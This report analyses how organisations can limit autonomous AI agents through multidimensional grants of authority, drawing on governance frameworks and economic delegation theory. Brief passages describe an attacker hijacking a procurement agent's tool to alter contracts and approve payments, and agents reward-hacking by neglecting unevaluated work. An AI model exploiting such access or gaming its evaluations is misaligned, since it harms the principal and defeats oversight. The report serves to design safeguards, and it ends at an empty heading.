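# Multidimensional grants of authority to autonomous AI agents

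## What a grant of authority contains

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly defines an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, acts on them partly on its own, and uses tools when a goal calls for them. Most agents that companies now run are built around a large language model, as chatbots are. Unlike a chatbot that only gives advice, an agent can place an order, send an email or change a record itself, so its mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them. An organisation that runs an agent therefore has to decide what the agent may do on its behalf, under which conditions and until when. A grant of authority is the statement that sets these terms, and the organisation or person that makes it is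 the principal.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to carry out actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. The company running the agent writes a list of tools, which are operations such as "look up a supplier" or "place an order", and specifies the inputs each one takes. It sends this list to the model with the task. The model returns a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as an order to a particular supplier for two boxes of paper. The company's own program carries out the operation and sends back the result. This repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another request.

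This gives the company an obvious place to put limits, since each request passes through a program it controls before anything happens. But some tools run on the model provider's servers (Anthropic runs web search and code execution itself), and the company usually receives the result once the operation is over. Other agents work a computer's screen and keyboard directly, and a tool list whose only entry is "use the computer" hardly limits them. Such an agent can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator.

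### Capability, authority, permission and approval

Suppose a company with 40,000 customers uses an agent to buy its office supplies and spare parts. The ordering tool rejects any order above $500. The IT department has also connected the agent to the supplier database, the contract folder and the system that emails customers, because the agent sometimes has to deal with a late delivery.

The company is invented, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a very similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments.

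Capability is what the agent is technically able to do. The purchasing agent can delete a supplier's record because its database login allows deletions. Authority is what the agent may do for the principal, and the company meant the agent's authority to cover purchases. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from a digital-identity standards body, Bucci and Lu observe that people keep the two apart through rules and professional norms. Software needs a built-in check to do this. Without one, capability and authority "collapse" into each other, and the agent is limited only by what it is able to do.

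A permission is a smaller unit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines it as a policy entry that allows one specific operation or access. One permission does not imply another, so an agent allowed to read a contract is not automatically allowed to send it to anyone. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive action or of an extension to the grant.

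An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. The agent proposes an $8,000 order, which is within the limit but has to wait because company policy also requires compliance clearance for that particular order. If the compliance department clears the order but withdraws the clearance while the order is queued, the system should refuse it, even though the agent's general authority has not changed. Shajari also treats feasibility as a separate question, because the account balance affects whether an order can go through but not whether it is authorised.

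### The four dimensions

A grant can limit an agent along four dimensions:

- Money: what the agent may spend or commit.
- Targets: the systems, records, accounts, suppliers, people or objects at which it may aim an action.
- Reversibility: how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action's effects.
- Affected parties: everyone who bears those effects, including people who never dealt with the principal.

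The purchasing agent has a firm limit on the first of these and none on the rest. The table lists three things it could do without triggering the $500 check.

| Action | Cost on the day | Dimension exceeded | Also touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails all 40,000 customers about a late delivery that concerns one of them | Almost nothing | Affected parties | Reversibility: nobody can unsend the email |
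| Deletes the records of suppliers that look inactive | Nothing | Targets: the job covered orders, not the supplier database | Reversibility, if there is no backup |
| Buys a $400 printer on terms that tie the company to the seller's toner for five years | $400 | Reversibility: no exit before the term ends | Money, in later years |

The printer is the debatable case, because a cap on the total commitment, including toner, rather than on the price of the order would have prevented part of the problem. The company would still lose its freedom to switch sellers, even if the toner turned out to be fairly priced. IMDA gives entering into a contract or sale as its example of a change that is hard to reverse because of the obligations that follow. Lowering the cap from $500 to $5 would stop the printer purchase, but no change to the cap would make the email or the deletion any harder.

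Reversibility is separate from approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether a person must approve an action as a choice about how the system works, while whether the action can be undone depends on the action itself. A customer email can't be recalled once it is sent, even if a manager approved it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also lists cost and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task. Its examples of irreversible tasks are executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation. Drafting the email or flagging the database entry counts as reversible, and either costs about the same as the irreversible version.

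An action can breach the affected-parties dimension alone, though the same action often breaches several dimensions at once. Biased selection of vendors is one of the harms that IMDA lists for agents. For example, the purchasing agent might always prefer one large supplier to smaller firms with equally good offers. Even if every order is under $500, every supplier is on the approved list, and the company could cancel any order the next day, the small firms still lose the business. They also have no say in how the company configures its agent.

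Written grants cover these dimensions unevenly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, includes a sample grant in which a user called Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The sample specifies an activity, an amount and a period, but not what the agent may trade, whether Alice could get out of the position afterwards, or who else might bear a loss. Shajari's much fuller scheme has eleven components, including resources, value or risk limits, delegation rights, approval requirements and an expiry. It has no separate component for reversibility or affected parties, so a principal who cared about them would have to write them in as operating constraints, though Shajari says the list of components is open to additions.

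Three further properties apply to all four dimensions. One is duration, as in Alice's two set times. Another is the number of actions. An agent that places 200 orders a day under a cap of $500 an order can spend $100,000 a day, and only a cumulative limit, which caps the total over a period or task, prevents this. Small batches of emails or deletions can add up in the same way. The last is the right to delegate. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job, so the grant has to specify whether they may do this and what authority they may pass on. The usual rule is attenuation, under which authority can only shrink as it is passed down.

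### One number or several

A grant of authority can set a separate limit on each dimension or link the limits through a joint budget or a score. With separate limits, an agent that has spent only $10 this month still may not email more customers than its email limit allows. Linked limits can let it use less of one dimension in exchange for more of another.

Reducing a grant of authority to one number loses information, because some grants can't be ranked against each other. Shajari calls one grant no more permissive than another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. Suppose one grant allows the purchasing agent $500 an order and no customer emails, and another allows it $200 an order and up to 1,000 emails. Each is more permissive than the other in one dimension, so the definition doesn't rank them. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.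 A single number ranks the two grants anyway, or makes them equal, which requires an exchange rate between dollars and emails. Somebody has to choose that rate, even if the person who reads the final score never sees it.

The most common single number is a level of autonomy. Such scales are old; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user directs everything at the lowest level, and at the highest can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also has a scale, with people ceding more control at each higher level.

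There is a good, mostly practical case for a short scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes from ExxonMobil, which had been running a review process for AI projects for two years. The reviewers include lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, and the paper warns that a scheme too complex for them will be applied inconsistently or "ignored altogether". The paper's five levels refer to observable behaviour and decision-making authority, so they should outlast any particular model. Reviewers first rate what the agent is capable of, which sets the highest level they may allow, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable or a lower level is appropriate.

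An outsider can also check a single level. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body confirms the maximum level at which an agent operates. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the car industry's levels of driving automation show that such a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. A company with hundreds of agents can put a digit beside each name and expect people to remember what it means, which would probably protect the company more than four carefully written limits that nobody maintains.

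A level mostly specifies when a person steps in, rather than what the agent is authorized to do. At the approver level, the purchasing agent turns to a person only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. Someone still has to specify that an email to 40,000 people is consequential and a $30 order is not. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for that level, along with users who approve without looking.

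The ExxonMobil levels carry more information, but they bundle oversight, scope and reversibility together, so giving an agent more latitude on one can mean giving it more on all three. At the third level, an agent may carry out multi-step work if a person approves its actions, the actions are reversible, or some safeguard limits the damage. This rules out an unapproved deletion with no backup. But suppose the company wants its agent to make small non-refundable purchases without asking, and has no safeguard against a wrong one. It would have to grant the fourth level, where people no longer oversee individual steps and the agent's scope grows from one workflow to a whole system.

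Advocates of autonomy levels partly concede that a single level does not fully describe an agent's authority. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent can do. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised all day but has only a calculator. Zheng and colleagues accept that a weaker system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The same seems true in practice. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one interviewee's organisation lets agents modernise old software autonomously but keeps high-stakes architectural decisions firmly under human control, so no single level describes how it uses agents.

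The other way to reduce a grant to one number is to use a composite score. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's potential for financial or operational harm from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, and feeds both into a model of overall risk. Scores can also be combined with separate limits. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives each software task budgets for money, risk and human attention, and treats a plan as feasible only if it fits all three. It then picks the feasible plan with the highest score, which is the expected value minus weighted terms for cost, expected loss from failure and human effort. These weights are exchange rates of the kind described above, but they do less harm here than in a grant that consists only of a score, because a plan that exceeds one budget is rejected however well it does on the others.

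### Where the evidence comes from

A direct test would give the same agents one combined limit in some organisations and separate limits in others, and compare the damage. Most of the evidence is indirect. Economic models can show when a combined limit on several decisions works better than separate ones, but only for an agent with the interests the model assumes. Authority matrices, the tables in which companies set out who may approve what, show which arrangements organisations have chosen, but not whether they work. Studies of officials and managers under spending limits cover real behaviour, but only that of people. Shajari notes that employees are also constrained by supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing their jobs, none of which transfers directly to software.

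Trading losses can show in detail how a firm lost heavily while staying within a limit, but they cannot show how often such limits hold, because they are a selection of disasters. Rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom armed forces may use force, apply where targets and bystanders matter more than money, and to people with training that no agent has. Technical standards show which limits software can currently express. Experiments can measure whether agents stay within their permissions, but usually on tasks that researchers have made up. Records of deployed agents are the most direct evidence, but they cover a short period and depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

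## Economic models of delegating several decisions

Economists compared separate and linked limits long before companies had AI agents, mostly in models of managers, regulators and governments. These models start from a problem that Bengt Holmström posed in the 1970s and developed in *On The Theory of Delegation*. An agent knows more than its principal about the circumstances of a decision, but the two prefer somewhat different actions. The principal can't reward good choices with money and can only decide in advance which actions to permit. The agent then takes the permitted action it likes best.

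Economists define an agent's bias as the gap between the action the agent prefers and the action the principal prefers. The term doesn't imply a motive, so an AI agent that regularly orders too much because of how its developers trained it has a bias in this sense.

### Why a single decision often gets a cap

Suppose the company in the purchasing example lets its agent decide how much to spend on spare parts each month, without the $500 limit on orders. The agent can see which machines are wearing out, and the company can't. Depending on what it sees, the agent's preferred amount is between $1,000 and $2,000, with every amount equally likely. The company would always prefer to spend $250 less than that amount.

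The arithmetic is simpler on a scale where 0 stands for $1,000 and 1 for $2,000. The agent's preferred amount, s, is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the company's is s − 1/4. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the amount the agent spends and the amount the company prefers.

- With full discretion the agent spends s, which is always 1/4 too much. The loss is (1/4)² = 1/16.
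- With no discretion the company fixes one amount in advance. The best choice is the average of its own preferred amounts, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, or $1,250. Its preferred amount varies evenly over a range of length 1, and the variance of such a range is 1/12, so the expected loss is 1/12.
- With a cap at c, the agent spends s when s is below c, and exactly c otherwise.

The best cap depends only on the months in which it binds, since moving it slightly changes nothing in the others. In those months s lies between c and 1, so the company's preferred amount averages (c + 1)/2 − 1/4. The company should raise the cap if this average is above c and lower it if the average is below c. The best cap is therefore where the two are equal, at c = 1/2, or $1,500.

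The cap doesn't bind in half the months. The loss in those months is 1/16, which contributes 1/32 to the average. In the other half, the agent spends 1/2 while the company's preferred amount is spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4. The average loss in those months is the variance of that range, (1/2)²/12 = 1/48, which contributes 1/96. The expected loss is therefore 1/32 + 1/96 = 1/24, lower than under full discretion or no discretion.

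No other set of permitted amounts does better here. A floor would be pointless, because the agent never spends too little. Forbidding some amounts in the middle of the range wouldn't help either, because the agent would round up about as often as down. It would overspend by as much on average, with larger errors. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions under which an unbroken range of permitted actions is best, and shows that these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Holmström also argued that such ranges are practical because they take little information or monitoring to enforce (quoted in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, Galperti, 2015).

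The answer changes if the principal knows less about the agent, or if the agent has to work for its information. Laussel and Long (2019) consider a politician whose preferred policy voters do not know, and find that both a floor and a cap are optimal. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study an agent that starts out uninformed but can learn the circumstances through effort. The best rule then sets a cap and also forbids the action the agent would have chosen without investigating, along with actions close to it. Removing this default gives the agent more reason to find out which alternative is better. That could matter for an AI agent that can place an order without first checking the stock.

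### Two decisions under one budget

A larger bias makes the single cap useless. For a bias of b, the calculation above gives a best cap of 1 − 2b, which reaches the bottom of the agent's range when b is 1/2. If the company instead prefers to spend $667 less than the agent, a bias of 2/3, any cap worth setting would bind every month.

Letting the agent choose from a menu of amounts doesn't help either. If the company permits two amounts with a midpoint of m, the agent takes the larger one whenever s is above m. In those months the company's preferred amount averages (1 + m)/2 − 2/3, which is below m for every m between 0 and 1, so the company would do better to remove the larger amount. Repeating the argument reduces any longer menu to a single amount. The company does best by fixing spending at 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, or $833, which leaves a loss of 1/12.

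But suppose the agent also buys office supplies. The range and bias are the same as for parts, and the two needs vary independently. The company could fix each amount at $833, or it could fix only the total at $1,667 and let the agent divide it.

The agent prefers to spend s₁ and s₂ on the two purchases. Like the company, it dislikes squared errors, so it splits the shortfall equally between the purchases, and the difference between the two amounts stays at s₁ − s₂. The company prefers s₁ − 2/3 and s₂ − 2/3, which also differ by s₁ − s₂. The bias cancels out, so the agent divides the money exactly as the company would.

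The only remaining error is in the total. The company wants the total to be s₁ + s₂ − 4/3 but has fixed it at −1/3, so the error is 1 − (s₁ + s₂), with variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Each purchase has half of this error and so a quarter of its variance. The loss per decision is therefore 1/24, half of what it would be without the joint budget.

For example, in a month when the agent wants $1,900 for parts and $1,300 for supplies, the company would choose $1,233 and $633. Under the joint budget, the agent spends $1,133 and $533, each $100 less than the company would choose. If each amount were fixed at $833, spending would be $400 below the company's choice for parts and $200 above it for supplies.

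The table gives the expected loss per decision, with the typical error (the square root of the loss) in dollars.

| Rule | Bias of 1/4 | Bias of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 1/16 ($250) | 4/9 ($667) |
| Each amount fixed | 1/12 ($289) | 1/12 ($289) |
| Best separate caps | 1/24 ($204) | 1/12 ($289) |
| Total fixed, division left to the agent | 1/24 ($204) | 1/24 ($204) |
| Best ceiling on the total | about 0.032 ($179) | 1/24 ($204) |

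A spending ceiling works better than a fixed total when the agent's bias is small, because the agent can spend less in months when it needs little. With the larger bias, the agent always wants to spend more than the total allows, so both rules result in the same spending.

The gain grows with the number of decisions. With n independent purchases of this kind under one fixed total, the loss per decision is 1/(12n), so the typical error falls to about $91 with ten purchases. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, finds more generally that with many independent decisions, a suitable cap brings the principal close to the result it would get with all of the agent's information.

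Frankel also covers biases that differ between decisions. If each bias is constant, the cap can be a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions. With squared losses like those above, the weights should be proportional to the biases. If the agent overspends twice as much on parts as on supplies, each dollar spent on parts should use up twice as much of the budget. The weights may therefore have little to do with how much the company cares about each kind of spending.

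### Unknown and unequal biases

In the example, a fixed total works for any bias that is the same for both purchases, since the difference between s₁ and s₂ doesn't depend on the bias. An earlier paper, *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011), applies this idea to a principal who is uncertain about the agent's preferences and wants the rule that gives the best result with the worst type of agent. The optimal rules include budgets, quotas and rankings. A company could require its agent to rank twenty deliveries by urgency. An agent that exaggerates the urgency of everything would produce the same ranking as one that exaggerates nothing. Frankel calls this aligned delegation because every type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences.

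A principal can benefit when an agent's bias differs between decisions. *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* (Koessler and Martimort, 2012) analyses an agent that makes two decisions based on one piece of information. If the conflict of interest differs between the two decisions, the principal always does strictly better by leaving the agent some choice than by leaving it none, even when the biases are so large that neither decision would be worth delegating alone.

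The principal achieves this through the spread between the two actions. Suppose the agent overspends heavily on parts and only slightly on supplies, and would itself like to spend the same on both. The company then wants a gap between the two amounts, while the agent wants none. The company can allow a higher total on condition that the agent widens the gap slightly beyond the company's ideal. This hurts the company very little but hurts the agent noticeably, so the agent accepts only when the need is great. The wider gap substitutes for a payment in a setting where the company and agent cannot pay each other. If the biases were equal, both sides would want the same gap, and widening it would hurt the company no less than the agent.

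### Category caps inside a budget

Most real budgets set a total and also limit spending in particular categories. It isn't obvious why a principal would want category limits if it agrees with the agent about how to divide any given total. Galperti studies this question using a government that always wants more public spending than society does but isn't biased toward any particular service. *A theory of personal budgeting* (Galperti 2019) applies the same reasoning to a person who plans to save but later gives in to the temptation to spend.

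In the personal version, the planner values present consumption and savings at θu + v, where u is the benefit of consumption, θ is how much consumption matters this month, and v is the benefit of savings. The later self values them at θu + βv, where β is between 0 and 1. A β close to 1 means a weak bias towards spending now. The planner can effectively cap total spending by setting a minimum for savings, and can also cap spending in each category.

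If the bias is weak enough, every optimal plan includes category caps that sometimes bind, but if it is strong enough, the optimal plan has only the limit on total spending. In Galperti's example, Ann overspends on clothes when she is out with one friend and on restaurants when she is out with another. A cap on her total spending has to be loose enough for weeks when she sees both, so it doesn't bind in weeks when she sees only one. A cap on clothes or restaurants can restrain her in those weeks.

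A category cap distorts how Ann divides her money, but the distortion is tiny when the cap only slightly reduces her spending in that category. Before the cap, the last dollar she spent on clothes was worth about as much to her as the last dollar she spent on restaurants, so moving a few dollars loses very little. Some of the money goes into savings instead, so even a small reduction benefits the planner. If Ann's bias is strong, however, she shifts all of the money to the uncapped category until she reaches the overall limit, and the cap distorts her spending without raising savings.

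Galperti concludes that a long list of rules may indicate a mild conflict of interest rather than a serious one. This conclusion depends on the principal not knowing in advance which category will matter most. If the principal does know, a limit on the total is usually enough. Sometimes the best plan instead caps every category and sets no separate limit on the total, because the caps already keep spending down. Galperti compares only plans made up of caps and floors, so a more complicated rule might do better.

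### When the principal doesn't know the circumstances

The joint budget halved the loss in the purchasing example because the needs for parts and supplies were independent. If their correlation is r, the loss per decision is (1 + r)/24. At r = 0.8 the loss is 0.075, slightly below the 0.083 from fixing each amount. At r = 1 the gain disappears, because both needs are always equal and the agent has nothing to trade off.

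A company that has just started using an agent may not know what r is. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, assume that the principal knows the agent's preferences but not how likely each circumstance is or how the circumstances of different decisions are related. They look for the rule with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable distribution of circumstances. Their rules can also assign lotteries, in which the agent reports what it has seen and the rule picks an action at random, with an average and a spread that depend on the report. The principal and the agent both dislike the spread, so it discourages exaggerated reports much as a price would.

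For a positive bias, the best rule for one decision divides the agent's possible reports into up to three regions. In the lowest, where the two sides disagree only a little, the agent gets the action it wants. In the middle region, each report leads to a different lottery, and in the highest, all reports lead to the same one. In the spare-parts example with a bias of 2/3, the formula guarantees an expected loss of at most about 0.216. A fixed amount can only guarantee a loss of at most 0.25, which occurs if the need is always at one end of the range.

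For several decisions, McGovern and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, applying this rule to each decision separately gives the best guarantee available, even compared with rules that link the decisions. The proof uses a bad case in which a single random draw determines the circumstances of every decision. The agent's preferred actions then move together, so the principal learns nothing new by comparing them. The joint budget of $1,667 does poorly by this standard. If both needs are at the top of their range, its loss is 0.25 per decision, the same as with two fixed amounts.

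The conditions are fairly strict. Losses must add up across decisions, and the decisions must be the same problem apart from a change of scale, a shift or a relabelling of the circumstances. If the principal's ideal action equals the state in every decision and the biases are constant, the biases must be the same size but can point in opposite directions. Several similar investment projects might qualify. McGovern and colleagues note that a linked rule might give a better guarantee when these conditions do not hold.

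Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that linking is harmful. A linked rule could match the guarantee and do better in ordinary conditions. A company with two years of purchasing records would give up savings if it planned only for the worst possible correlation.

In Frankel's *Aligned Delegation*, the principal should link decisions because it knows the distribution of circumstances but not the agent's preferences. McGovern and colleagues find no gain from linking when the principal knows the agent's preferences and is unsure of the distribution. Companies that run AI agents are often unsure about both. McGovern and colleagues mention a result by Alonso, Gan and Hu that comes closer to this case, in which the principal knows the agent's ideal action but little about how the agent ranks the others. Even if the distribution of circumstances is also unknown, the principal gets the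 best guarantee by permitting a convex set of actions, meaning that any mixture of two permitted actions is also permitted. Separate caps and a ceiling on the total both define convex sets, so convexity alone doesn't settle the choice between them.

### What carries over to AI agents

Some of the assumptions in these economic models suit software better than people. Bonuses don't affect an AI agent's choices, and the company can easily stick to its rule by using a program that rejects forbidden requests. Unlike with a manager, the company can also measure the agent's bias by running it on last year's cases and comparing its orders with those an experienced buyer would have placed, though the estimate may not hold after the next model update. Another assumption is that the agent reads the circumstances correctly, but an AI agent can misunderstand a stock report.

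The joint budget is sensitive to errors in the estimated bias. Suppose the company thinks the agent has the same bias for both purchases, but the biases differ by d. The agent then shifts d/2 from one purchase to the other, and the loss per decision rises from 1/24 to 1/24 + d²/4. Once d exceeds about 0.41, or $410, the company would have been better off fixing both amounts. An attacker who takes over the agent can cause a much larger loss, because a joint budget lets the attacker put the entire total into one purchase.

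These risks are tolerable for ordinary purchases, because the worst outcome is a wasted budget. The theory therefore gives reasonable support for putting similar purchases under one monthly total, perhaps with caps on a few categories. It gives much less support for a single limit that covers both spending and irreversible harm.

Trading one decision against another makes sense only if a little too much of one thing roughly offsets a little too little of another. If the purchasing agent saves $300 on paper and uses the slack to delete the only copy of the supplier records, the savings can't restore them. The company could try to prevent this by giving deletions a very high weight in the budget. But the right weight in Frankel's model depends on how far the agent overdoes deletions, and a weight high enough to rule them out amounts to a separate limit.

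Squared losses also misrepresent irreversible harm. Under a squared loss, deleting ten records too many is as bad as deleting ten too few, even though the company can still delete the remaining ten later. Squared losses also leave out the options that an irreversible action removes, such as changing printer suppliers during a five-year toner contract. Linking many decisions helps because errors average out over time, but this is of little use if one of those errors ends the business.

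If no saving elsewhere can compensate for an irreversible harm, the grant should limit that harm separately, so that the agent can't earn permission to cause it by saving on other decisions. This argument doesn't need the theorem of McGovern and colleagues, whose symmetry condition fails here because deleting records differs from buying paper in more than scale.

Separate limits can fail when two actions together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Deleting either the supplier records or their backup does little damage as long as the other still exists. Separate limits could therefore allow both deletions, and an agent that made both would leave the company with no copy of the records. A joint budget could also allow both if it counted each deletion as a small loss. The company needs a rule that makes permission for one action depend on the other, such as one that blocks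 the deletion of any record without a working backup.

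## Why a limit on one quantity does not bound the others

Formally, a grant of authority is the set of actions an agent may take. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls this set a delegation envelope. Its example is an agent that rebooks business trips and may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. All three conditions must hold, so the agent has to ask before booking an international flight even if it is $100 cheaper.

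On its own, the $200 condition would rule out expensive changes but permit every cheap one, including a cheap flight to a country where the traveller has no visa. Even a tight limit on one dimension excludes only the actions that exceed it, and the remaining actions can still be dangerous in other ways.

### Ceilings and weighted scores

Suppose a company scores each action its purchasing agent proposes from 0 to 1 on money, irreversibility and affected parties. With separate ceilings, it permits an action only if every score is within its own limit. With a weighted score, it permits an action if the weighted average of the three scores is below a threshold. A weighted score is a linked limit, like the joint budgets in delegation theory, but it lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another within a single action.

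Suppose an agent proposes to delete old supplier records that have no backup. The deletion scores 1.0 on irreversibility, 0.1 on money and 0.2 on affected parties. With equal weights, the average is (1.0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.43. A threshold of 0.5 on the average allows the deletion, but a ceiling of 0.5 on each score blocks it because the irreversibility score is too high.

This comparison is a little unfair to the weighted score. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so a threshold of 0.5 on the average permits everything that ceilings of 0.5 permit and much more. If all combinations of the three scores were equally common, the ceilings would permit one-eighth of actions and the threshold on the average would permit half. The share of combinations that add up to less than s is s³/6 (for s up to 1), which equals one-eighth when s is about 0.909, so an equally strict threshold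 for the average is about 0.303.

| Action | Money | Irreversibility | Affected parties | Average | Ceilings of 0.5 | Average below 0.5 | Average below 0.303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete supplier records | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.43 | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |
| Delete an internal file | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| Place a large, returnable order | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
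| Place an order close to every ceiling | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Permit | Permit | Refuse |

The stricter threshold blocks the deletion of the supplier records, but it still allows an action that scores 0.9 on irreversibility and zero on the other dimensions. A maximum score on one dimension is enough to block an action only if that dimension's weight is at least as large as the threshold. With three dimensions, this can be true of all of them only if the threshold is one-third or lower. With ten, the threshold would have to be one-tenth or lower, which would also block actions that are only slightly risky on every dimension. The ceilings can also be too strict, since they block a large order that the company could return.

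Several published schemes use weighted scores. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates an agent's action from 0 to 100. Under its sample thresholds, an action below 30 is approved automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person. The supplier deletion would score 43. Because a low average can hide one dominant risk, *AURA* also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, and the deletion would score about 81 out of 100 for unevenness. The second measure helps only if the company acts on both numbers. An action that scores 0.8 on irreversibility and zero on everything else averages 27, so it would be approved automatically under the sample thresholds, even though *AURA* advises reviewing the outlier when risk is uneven.

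*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, how far their effects spread and how often their policy changes. Extra controls become mandatory when the weighted average reaches 2.5, and each institution chooses its own weights. With equal weights, a system with the worst rating, 3, for both reversibility and spread, a 2 for autonomy and a 1 for policy changes would average 2.25, so the extra controls would not be mandatory.

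In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) certify an agent only for a stated level of autonomy, setting, set of actions and set of controls. The certificate lapses if the agent goes outside any of these. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement can't get one, however well it performs on average.

A scheme can also combine the two approaches. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring agents, first rates how irreversible an action is, from 0 for reading data to 0.9 for a committed payment. It then weights other factors by industry. In finance, half the weight goes to whether anyone can establish who was responsible. This is sensible for an insurer, which has to settle claims, but a company trying to prevent losses would probably choose different weights.

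### Where separate ceilings fail

The last order in the table stays just under every ceiling. It might be for $490 of custom-cut parts that the supplier will take back only at half price, and a mistake would hold up work in several departments. Each problem is tolerable alone, but together they may be worse than the large, returnable order that the ceilings block. The company could keep the ceilings and also require an average below 0.4, so that the score can only make the grant stricter.

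Limits on single actions also fail when small actions add up, such as many orders that are each under the $500 cap. A weighted score for each action has the same problem. Armesto and Kolb therefore require each step to pass a test and the whole sequence to pass another, which covers cumulative risk and the order of the steps. For example, an institution may let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

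A cumulative limit must also specify what it counts. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a separate framework from AURA, measures an action's scale by the number of distinct people, files, records or services it touches directly. If a company added this up over a month, a customer who received 40 emails could count once or 40 times. A limit on distinct customers restricts how many people a mistake can reach, while a limit on emails restricts how many any one customer can receive. Irreversibility is harder to add up when actions depend on each other, as when an agent deletes both the supplier records and their backup.

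### What happens to unmeasured work

Limits determine what an agent may do, but its choices within them depend on what its training and evaluation reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a similar problem in people, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers for their students' test results. Critics of this expect teachers to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

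In the model, pay rises linearly with measured performance, and the measurements contain random error. The best bonus for a measured task depends on B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and the worker gives up half a unit, this equals 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the employer should pay no bonus even though the measured task is valuable.

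Holmstrom and Milgrom get an even stronger result for a building contractor, where the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. The homeowner can measure whether the work is on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job without any attention to detail is worthless. Apart from pay, the contractor cares only about the total amount of effort, and enjoys work up to a point. Any bonus for punctuality would make the contractor put all effort into finishing on time, while a fixed fee leaves the contractor willing to divide the effort as the homeowner asks.

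The result depends heavily on whether the tasks compete for effort. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task increases work on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that restrictions can replace rewards. An employer who can't measure an employee's main work well should rule out more of the activities that compete with it. A ban on personal phone calls, for instance, is easier to enforce than a rule that they take up no more than 2% of working hours. Their analysis of restrictions fits grants of authority better than their analysis of bonuses does, because a grant restricts an agent without paying it.

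*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents, with limited computation in place of a worker's limited effort. The agent gives each aspect of quality a weight that depends partly on how that aspect is evaluated and partly on how far training has given the agent the principal's priorities. Suppose two aspects matter equally to the principal, and the agent's weights depend half on the evaluation and half on those priorities. If the evaluation covers only one aspect and values it as highly as the principal does, the agent gives that aspect a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated aspect, whereas the principal would want 50%.

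Giving an agent more tools makes full evaluation harder, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of things to check can grow much faster than the number of tools. Wang and Huang propose testing whether the same model neglects unevaluated work more when given more tools, but don't run the experiment.

They also argue that a single overall score loses the most information. That seems too strong, because the principal's objective in their own model is a single weighted sum, and an agent that maximised exactly that sum would do what the principal wants. In practice, it is hard to find the right weights and to measure everything they apply to.

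### Optimising an incomplete goal

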